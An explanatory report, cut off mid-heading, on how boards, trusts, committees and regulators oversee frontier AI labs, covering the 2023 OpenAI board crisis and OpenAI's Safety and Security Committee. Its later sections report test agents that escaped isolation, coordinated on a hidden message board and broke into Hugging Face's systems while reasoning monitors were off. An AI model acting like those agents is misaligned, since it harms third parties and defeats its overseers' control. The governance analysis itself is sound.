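# Distributed and external oversight of frontier AI labs: how boards and third-party checks work in practice

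## Who makes the decisions at a frontier AI lab?

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops some of the most capable AI models in existence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Oversight of a lab means that people other than its chief executive can learn about its most important decisions, question them and sometimes stop them. Some of these people are part of the company's own structure, as directors, trustees or members of a safety committee. Others work outside it, in testing organisations, courts and government agencies. The law still leaves most decisions to the companies, so much of the oversight depends on how a handful of them govern themselves.

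### The decisions at stake

A lab first decides to train a model, which commits large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months. It then decides when its own staff may use the model, often to write code and run experiments for the next one. Releasing the model to customers is a separate decision, usually made later. Anthropic announced decisions of all three kinds on 30 November 2026. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. It had also paused launches, and it would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research on more capable ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a proactive step to improve security and alignment (how well a model's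 behaviour fits what its developers intend), rather than a response to an incident.

Labs also pause training under pressure. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Kahn (2026) put the pause at two weeks.

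A lab also decides whether to disclose an incident, but it must recognise the incident first. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests, where it found three incidents, later four, in which its models had got into real organisations' systems.

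The remaining decision is what goes into the lab's safety framework, its written policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what safeguards they require. Typically, the lab tests whether a model can, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon, and a model that crosses the framework's threshold needs stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since published their own, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these documents.

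A lab that writes its own framework can also change it. Anthropic's (2026) version history and the July 2026 edition of its framework together show nine versions in under three years, five of them since February 2026. Most of the changes were small, and one gave Anthropic's trustees new powers over outside review. The large February rewrite dropped the company's commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

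### From shareholders to staff

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a corporation's board of directors manages the company or directs its management. Shareholders don't run the business, but they ordinarily elect the directors, and by default the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director without giving a reason. The board normally hires and fires the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day and delegates to staff.

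Directors have authority over the chief executive, but they see mostly reports that the chief executive's staff prepare for them. The law protects directors who rely on these reports in good faith.

A company can change the pattern in its certificate of incorporation, its founding document. It may create a special class of stock whose holders elect some of the directors, and only that class can then remove those directors without cause. Anthropic uses this arrangement to let the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of trustees without a financial stake, elect a majority of its board. A board may also delegate much of its authority to a committee of directors.

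Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide, divides this duty into loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company rather than for oneself, which includes making a real effort to ensure the company obeys the law. Care means making informed decisions, and courts intervene only over gross negligence. The business judgment rule, a legal presumption, keeps judges from second-guessing a decision that directors without conflicts of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly.

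A board is on safe legal ground if it delays a profitable model because a disaster would ruin the company, and in most cases also if it releases the same model after reading the reports and judging the risk acceptable.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form that Delaware introduced in 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation, but give no formula for weighting them.

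The first written ruling on what this means for directors came only on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing*. According to Greco and Guarnera's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026), MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, accepted a deal that let two of its lenders raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the directors should have sought the best price, as directors of an ordinary company must when they sell control. The court held that PBC directors have no such duty, because a duty to maximise price would contradict the duty to balance. The statute protects any balancing decision that is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. The court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had conceded that the directors were disinterested and had challenged only their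 failure to seek a better price, not the rest of their balancing.

The board of a public benefit corporation may put safety ahead of profit with little fear of a lawsuit. But under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of their interest in the public benefit, so someone harmed by a model cannot sue to enforce the company's stated purpose, though they may have other claims. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce it. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

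In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, the 2% stake needed to sue is worth $10 billion. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 lowered the threshold for its own stockholders to $2 million, which a modest fund could meet. Winning would still be hard, since the plaintiffs would have to overcome the same protection that defeated the MPower stockholders. They may also have little evidence, because the company must report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to stockholders. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the purpose, and some of them will prefer profit. *Drakes Landing* concerned investors who wanted a better price, so it did not test a claim that directors had given the public too little weight.

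### Five kinds of decision right

A decision right is a recognised power over a decision. These rights vary widely in strength, and much confusion about AI companies comes from mistaking a right to hear about a decision for a right to stop it. The examples below come from Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and from Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), which describes both companies' structures.

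| Right | What the holder can do | If the holder does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Learn of a decision and its grounds | The decision stands | Anthropic's board and LTBT receive each Risk Report, a periodic assessment of its models' dangers, after executives approve it |
| To advise | Recommend a course | The decision-maker goes ahead without the advice | OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards |
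| To approve | Give or withhold a consent that the rules require | The decision waits | Anthropic's board approves changes to the framework |
| To veto | Halt what someone else has decided | The decision goes ahead | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release |
| To appoint and remove | Choose and replace those who decide | The same people go on deciding | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's commercial company |

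An approval rule requires a board to act before a release can go ahead, while a veto rule requires a committee to act to stop it. If the members hesitate and do nothing, the release is blocked under an approval rule but goes ahead under a veto rule.

A body's rights can depend on the question being decided. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the framework, normally decide whether to approve a Risk Report and the plans that depend on it. The board and the trust learn of the decision afterwards. But both must approve the report first if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the same risk anyway.

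*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies and found that only three had oversight by a board-level risk committee. Nine scored 10% or below on that measure, and in most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to proceed.

Suppose a lab has finished training a model and plans to release it in eight weeks. The lab has already made some of the decisions. Its board probably approved the money for the chips before anyone could say with confidence what the model would be able to do. Refusing would have been easiest then, but the board would also have had the least evidence to base its decision on.

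Staff start using the model in the first week, before it is released, so a body with a right to be informed about releases is told nothing. Anthropic's policy narrows this gap by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed. Staff may have been using the model for some time by then.

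Around the third week, safety staff, and perhaps an outside evaluator, test the model and write down their recommendations. They need access to the model itself, preferably including a version with its safeguards switched off, because a summary from the team that wants to launch it is a poor substitute. They also need enough time to look for problems that the lab's standard tests miss.

The chief executive approves the release in week six. If the rules also require the board's consent, the directors need the test results, the advice and any dissent, and someone other than the chief executive who can explain them. A committee with a veto needs the same papers and the launch date. If it learns of the launch from the press, it can still order the lab to withdraw the model from its own service, but it can't recall the model's weights (the numbers that make it run) if the lab has published them.

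The body that appoints directors is badly placed to stop this release, because replacing a board takes time and the new directors will mostly affect the next model. The prospect of removal may make sitting directors more careful, but only if the appointing body can find out who knew what, who objected and who overruled the objections.

### Checks inside and outside the company

Distributed oversight means that several bodies inside the structure share power, such as the trustees, directors and executives at Anthropic, or a foundation and the company it controls. External oversight comes from outside the company, from an evaluator, auditor, court or regulator.

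One argument for sharing power inside a lab is that the law already gives the board authority over everything the company does. Directors can read confidential results and act the same day, without having to prove a legal violation. Requiring several people to agree also prevents one executive's ambition or bad judgement from deciding the outcome. But these people all belong to the same company, which makes them a weaker check. They may own its stock, owe their seats to its founders, or come to see its problems as management does.

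An outsider can avoid those ties and hold several labs to one standard. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the labs' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". However, outsiders have less power than insiders and know less about the labs. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most labs an outsider can ask, warn or publish, "but cannot stop anything".

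Critics say both kinds of oversight slow decisions, blur responsibility and hold back one company while its rivals carry on. They are right about the delay. Anthropic asks its external reviewers to comment on a Risk Report within 30 days, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A review adds less delay if it runs alongside the lab's own testing than if it starts when testing ends.

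Blurred responsibility seems the easiest of the three to repair. If five bodies review a release, each can assume another has done the hard checking. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose naming one owner for every consequential decision and recording, before anyone acts on it, who challenged it and what came of the challenge.

The argument from competition is the most serious. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment mainly because it reasoned that if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but point out that Anthropic could have promised more on its own without giving up much, such as requiring board sign-off before it deploys models above a certain capability level.

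Events since then slightly weaken the argument that fear of rivals keeps labs from pausing. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks and Anthropic delayed a run for at least six, and neither waited for its competitors to agree. Labs can evidently manage pauses of weeks, but none has tried one of many months, for which the fear of rivals is most plausible. That fear is also a better reason for rules that bind every lab than for leaving the decision to each chief executive. Anthropic's own policy comes close to this position, concluding that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

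### Four tests of a check

Whether a check can work depends on four things, and it can fail on any one of them.

A person or body has legal power over a decision only if a statute, a certificate of incorporation or a contract grants it. A right to halt releases does not by itself cover training or internal use. A lab's voluntary policy is less binding than its certificate of incorporation because the company can amend the policy.

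The holder must get enough information, early enough to change the outcome, and must have some way to check what management reports. At OpenAI, insiders with full access took two months to understand the first signs of trouble. A committee that meets every quarter would have done no better.

An overseer's independence depends on who appoints them, who pays them, who can dismiss them, and whether they gain when the company grows. An independent director, who is not an executive and has no material tie to the company beyond the board seat, is independent in some of these ways but may still depend on the chief executive for every document.

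**Willingness to accept the consequences.** When someone uses a power over a company, the company can lose revenue and staff, and the holder of the power can lose their position. OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, and within days he was back and most of them were leaving the board. Willingness is the hardest test to apply from outside, because a veto may go unused either because nothing has gone wrong or because its holder would never dare to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask labs to show that somebody has used a stop mechanism, or tested it in front of independent observers, and otherwise to admit that neither has happened.

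## What happened when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive?

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had fired him had agreed to leave the board. The board had lawfully used its strongest right. Much of the explanation for what followed the firing came out only in 2026, when the people involved testified under oath in a lawsuit.

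### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and its founders were already discussing who should be able to stop a dangerous release. In emails listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Altman suggested a small safety board to Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, and called it the "'second key' for releasing anything that could be dangerous". A month later, Altman wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

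In 2023, the board relied on a different power, its authority to hire and fire OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI had created a commercial company under the nonprofit in 2019 to raise capital, and that structure lasted until the 2025 restructuring. Investors and employees could own stakes in the company, but a cap limited their returns. Microsoft held a minority stake and had no board seat.

The nonprofit's directors governed all of OpenAI. On the day of the firing, OpenAI (2023) stated that their responsibility was to advance its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses human abilities, benefits all of humanity. The independent directors owned no equity in OpenAI, and no investor could vote them out.

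Six people sat on the board that November. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three more directors had left earlier in the year and nobody had replaced them, so a majority was four votes instead of five. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director by written consent, without warning or a meeting.

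In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of sworn testimony from October 2025, Sutskever said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". On 16 November Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed the document dismissing Altman, as Field reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). Altman and Brockman did not sign.

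### From Friday to Wednesday

In its announcement on Friday, the board gave only one reason for firing Altman. It said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in doing their job, but it gave no example. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as a director but expected him to stay on as president. Brockman quit within hours, and three senior researchers followed. Microsoft had almost no notice of the firing.

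By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return and the directors were discussing it. The firing had put in doubt a planned share sale, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would let employees sell some of their stakes.

Sutskever testified that the directors also held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies and putting Anthropic's people in charge. He was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

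On Sunday Altman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati, whom the board had appointed two days earlier, planned to rehire him. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. They said in a second statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

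Microsoft responded on Monday by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. Nadella had offered to hire every OpenAI employee. In a letter, staff threatened to move to Microsoft en masse unless the board resigned, and 745 of about 770 employees (roughly 97%) signed it that day. Field puts the eventual number at more than 750. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the firing.

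Shear did not give the board much support either. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account of the leadership changes, he threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday. Altman would return as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers also joined. Altman and Brockman gave up their seats for the time being, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. He returned on Wednesday 22 November, and the share sale went ahead.

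### What the directors did not know

The directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Toner testified that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things," Daily Journal reported. Shivon Zilis, a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The directors were also surprised to find that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he maintained that he did not benefit from it.

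Other complaints concern the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes two. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval.

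Microsoft ran the Indian test of GPT-4 through its Bing search engine after OpenAI had advised against it, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which draws on an investigation by The New Yorker. If the account is right, Altman's fault was keeping news of the test from the directors.

Another dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she replied "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever had included the episode in his memo to the independent directors. Under questioning in 2025, he said he "knew it through secondhand knowledge" and conceded that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB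 or whether Altman had wanted it to.

These accounts matter because the directors had no dependable way to learn whether a safety review had taken place. They depended on what Altman told them and, some months later, on what someone else had noticed. None of the accounts describes a dangerous model reaching the public.

*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that McCauley also testified that Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Toner, whose published paper implied some criticism of OpenAI. Sutskever confirmed part of the background, including that he thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate", discussed Toner's departure with Altman and, at one point at least, supported it. Altman was therefore discussing the removal of a director whose job was to oversee him in the weeks before he was fired.

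The directors' evidence came mainly from two executives, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he believed that if Altman knew his conduct was being discussed, he "would just find a way to make them disappear", referring to the discussions. The memo named several people the directors might want to talk to. Sutskever did not speak to any of those he was asked about, and he told OpenAI's lawyer that it had not occurred to him to do so. He also knew of no director who had spoken to them.

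### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings that was a few hundred words long, but it did not publish the report itself.

WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman, and judged that the board's public statement accurately described the directors' reasons. It found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or from worries about finances or the pace of development. This finding contradicts press reports from the week of the crisis that tied the firing to a supposed breakthrough called Q*. It is more consistent with the testimony about the DSB. No director claimed that GPT-4 Turbo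 was unsafe, but some thought they could not believe what Altman told them, including about safety reviews.

The lawyers were more critical of the procedure. They found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had expected the firing to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI.

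WilmerHale's most quoted finding is that the board acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI presented this as a vindication, and on the same day the board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. But little short of serious misconduct obliges a board to fire a chief executive. In a wide range of other cases the board has to use its judgement, and WilmerHale placed this firing among them. Toner and McCauley did not change their view. "Deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable," they said in a statement that appeared in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024).

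Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that restored Altman. According to Luciano-Adams in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (2026), one of Altman's conditions for returning was that he could vet the new board, with Nadella's approval. The two men's independence came up at the deposition, and Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt it. Still, outsiders cannot check whether the evidence supports the summary without the full report.

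### The trial

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business. He had given the charity $38 million. He asked the court to send $150 billion to a charitable trust and to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure (Fortune, 2026). After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. On 18 May 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. Musk said he would appeal (KTVU's *Live updates*, 2026).

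The court decided the case on the basis of a deadline, so it never ruled on whether Altman had misled the directors or whether they had been right to fire him. The trial is still useful here for its sworn testimony, though nearly every witness had something at stake. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats. Sutskever had founded a competing company, still held a stake in OpenAI and thought that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Murati had her own startup. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Altman denied the central charge: "I was not trying to deceive the board."

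Some of the most telling evidence went against the interests of the people who gave it. Sutskever gained nothing by admitting that he had not checked his own memo. Musk's lawyer played the jury a clip from a 2024 podcast in which Altman said that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a kind of governance failure.

### Why the firing did not last

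Four directors removed Altman with their signatures, as the documents allowed, and nobody had to go to court to enforce the decision. Altman pointed out at the trial that the same board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors. The directors gave way on Tuesday because the company's employees were no longer willing to work under their decision.

Because Altman, the chief executive, controlled most of the information that reached the board, the directors built their case in secret from material that two of his subordinates supplied. Secrecy is a fair reason for not warning Altman, but a weaker one for not interviewing even one or two of the witnesses named in the memo. Sutskever attributed the haste to the board's inexperience and did not cite secrecy.

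The directors had told the staff that Altman was not candid. The staff wanted to know what he had not been candid about, but the directors could not, or would not, explain. Murati was the person best placed to answer. Her complaints had helped persuade the board, yet she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Toner complained that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team what she had told the board. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own position would shape the outcome.

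The board was still wrong to depend on Murati. Before dismissing a chief executive, directors need to know whether the successor will defend the decision in public, and the board could have asked her on the Thursday. Both interim chief executives later demanded reasons from the board.

Once employees had turned against the board, Microsoft made their threat to leave credible. Employees who walk out normally lose their salaries, their colleagues and the computing power they need for their work, but Microsoft was offering all three, under Altman. Its offer also weakened the directors' best argument for keeping to their decision. When executives warned them that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied, by Sutskever's account, that this could be consistent with the mission. That position is defensible if destroying the company stops the work, but if 97% of the staff were about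 to continue it inside Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them, keeping to the decision would achieve the opposite of what the directors wanted.

It is harder to judge how much money influenced events. Employees had a direct interest in rescuing the share sale, and Nadella testified that he had acted to prevent OpenAI from imploding and Microsoft from losing its investment. Sutskever denied that he had worried about his own equity. Nobody knows how many people signed the letter to protect their shares, and some may have signed out of loyalty or anger at the board. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, so the letter is poor evidence of how much they trusted him.

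The three outside directors were independent. They held no equity, and they voted against Altman, the chief executive. But they were also distant from the company. Sutskever saw McCauley at the offices about as often as there were board meetings, and believed that Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time. Few employees are likely to have known them well enough to take their word over Altman's.

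The directors also had the will to act, at least at first. Over the weekend Murati told Altman by text that they "don't care if everyone quits". On Sunday they refused to bring him back, although the investors, the executives and much of the staff already opposed them. Sutskever was the first director to change sides. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", and when they did, he joined them.

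### Structure, conduct or cause

People who blame the structure can cite Altman's words on the podcast. They can also point out that the nonprofit controlled the company's shares and offices but not its employees, who owned stakes in the business and could leave. A board whose duty is to a mission will sometimes have to make employees poorer, and OpenAI gave its directors no way to offset that loss. If they are right, even a careful, well-explained firing would have met fierce resistance.

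The case against the directors' conduct has the most evidence. WilmerHale and the man who wrote the memo both criticised the process. Murati's testimony and Shear's ultimatum show that people the board needed were asking for reasons and not getting them. But Altman needed only a weekend to organise, and any warning would have given him more time.

The claim that Altman did not deserve to be fired is the weakest of the three. It rests on his denial, the phrase "did not mandate removal" and gaps in the memo. But Toner, McCauley, Murati and Zilis have since testified to parts of the pattern from their own experience, and WilmerHale accepted that the loss of trust was genuine. A board has a serious reason to replace a chief executive whose account of safety reviews it cannot rely on. Whether that was reason enough in November 2023 depends on facts about the DSB that the directors did not establish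 at the time.

The decision might well have survived if the directors had handled it better, since they lost their chosen successor and one of their own four votes over matters they could have settled beforehand. But better handling would not have removed Microsoft's offer or the employees' stakes. In March 2024 the new board added three directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline gives directors information that does not pass through the chief executive, which the old board badly needed. None of these changes would stop the staff from following a dismissed chief executive to an investor willing to hire them all.

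## Can the OpenAI Foundation stop the company it controls?

On paper, the OpenAI Foundation can halt the release of any OpenAI model and replace the directors of the company that builds the models. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has formally asked for a delay twice, apparently without resistance, but no public account shows the Foundation stopping something that OpenAI's management was determined to do. The Foundation's current powers date mostly from October 2025, when OpenAI replaced the structure that had failed in November 2023.

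### What California and Delaware obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would keep a minority stake and fund work in health care, education and science. But OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, because both supervise charities and the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. It completed the restructuring that October after accepting 20 conditions.

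The conditions appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and in a largely matching statement from Delaware. The Foundation holds a special share class, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Both the Foundation and other shareholders can remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by advocacy groups and a former OpenAI employee, explains that shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. It owned 26% of the shares at the time, so if each share carries one vote, about 90% of the other shares would have had to support a removal that the Foundation opposed.

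Directors of an ordinary PBC may put safety ahead of profit. On safety and security issues, the memorandum requires OpenAI's directors to do so by considering only the mission and disregarding stockholders' financial returns. It counts everything the SSC decides as a safety and security issue but does not otherwise define the term. A decision to order chips for a much larger training run, for example, could be treated as a safety issue or as ordinary business.

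The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation and oversees both the development and release of models. It can require safeguards or halt a release even when a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

Under the memorandum, the committee is also to have "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, through a contract between the company and the Foundation. If this is a true approval right, the company cannot launch without the committee's consent. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need its consent.

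The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, held the post at the restructuring and still does. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the same safety information as its directors. OpenAI also had a year to ensure that a second director served only on the Foundation's board.

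The attorneys general mostly got the right to be informed. California's attorney general must get 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a cut in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The office can hire experts to review such a deal at the Foundation's expense. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet the office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. If the attorneys general object, they have to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

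The nonprofit gave up a lot of authority: it had controlled the management of the whole business and reserved the right to govern AGI once OpenAI built it. Not For Private Gain judged the result much better than the 2024 proposal but still contrary to the charity's purpose.

### From test results to a launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides whether to release a model. OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release. If it reaches the Critical threshold, which marks an unprecedented kind of threat, it needs safeguards during development too.

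Staff first test the model and write a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of company leaders. The SAG can ask for deeper tests and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the model has crossed one, staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report. The SAG then recommends release, more evaluation or stronger protection.

The chief executive or a designee makes the decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Management can also decide without the SAG, which explicitly has no power to "filibuster". Management appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair.

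The SSC comes last in the sequence. It has "visibility" into the process and can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse management's decisions. The SSC is the only one of these bodies that the chief executive does not appoint, but it learns about a model mainly from people who work for the chief executive. When OpenAI made the committee independent in September 2024, Peters reported in The Verge that company leadership would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases.

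In 2023, OpenAI's directors could not reliably find out whether a safety review had taken place. The SSC has better access to information because it can demand the reports and Kolter can sit in on the company's meetings. But the right to demand a report only helps if the committee knows there is something to ask about.

### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026, which Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes from the transcript. Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company.

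Kolter was in the best position to know, and his sworn testimony suggests that launches normally wait for the committee's review. That would make the committee's power closer to a right of approval than to a power reserved for emergencies. But the public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. Both requests may predate the restructuring, since the committee already had authority to delay releases in 2024. The lack of pushback may show that management respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything that would seriously hurt the business.

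### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested the Foundation's oversight of development. OpenAI was training and evaluating models it was not about to release, and its staff repeatedly decided whether to continue. The dates below come from Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's reports and press coverage.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|
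| From 12 May | AI agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages on an improvised board. A team noticed that month but did not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server. Staff repaired it, which also erased the message board |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
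| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems. Only afterwards did OpenAI realise that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part |

On 27 June and again on 7 July, someone could have kept the evaluations switched off until OpenAI understood what the agents were doing. OpenAI has also acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

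Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC played any part in these events, or whether anyone had told it about the earlier containment failures. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation. This is a natural role for the committee, but a thorough investigation would also have to examine what the committee itself was told and what it asked.

The committee had the authority to step in, since its remit covers development, but there seems to have been no rule that would have brought the matter to it. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, staff assess the severity of a safety incident and notify "appropriate internal teams". The framework does not mention the SSC at that point. Kolter has a right to the safety information that the company's directors receive, but that would not have helped either if nobody had told the directors.

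The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the company as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, it would be useful to know how many of those cases reached the committee, and how quickly.

After the break-in, OpenAI held back certain larger training runs beyond its two-week pause. It also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role, Fortune reported. Altman explained the slowdown on X, writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). These substantial steps are evidence of what management will do after a public failure, but they don't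 show that the Foundation made management act.

### Rules for a Critical model

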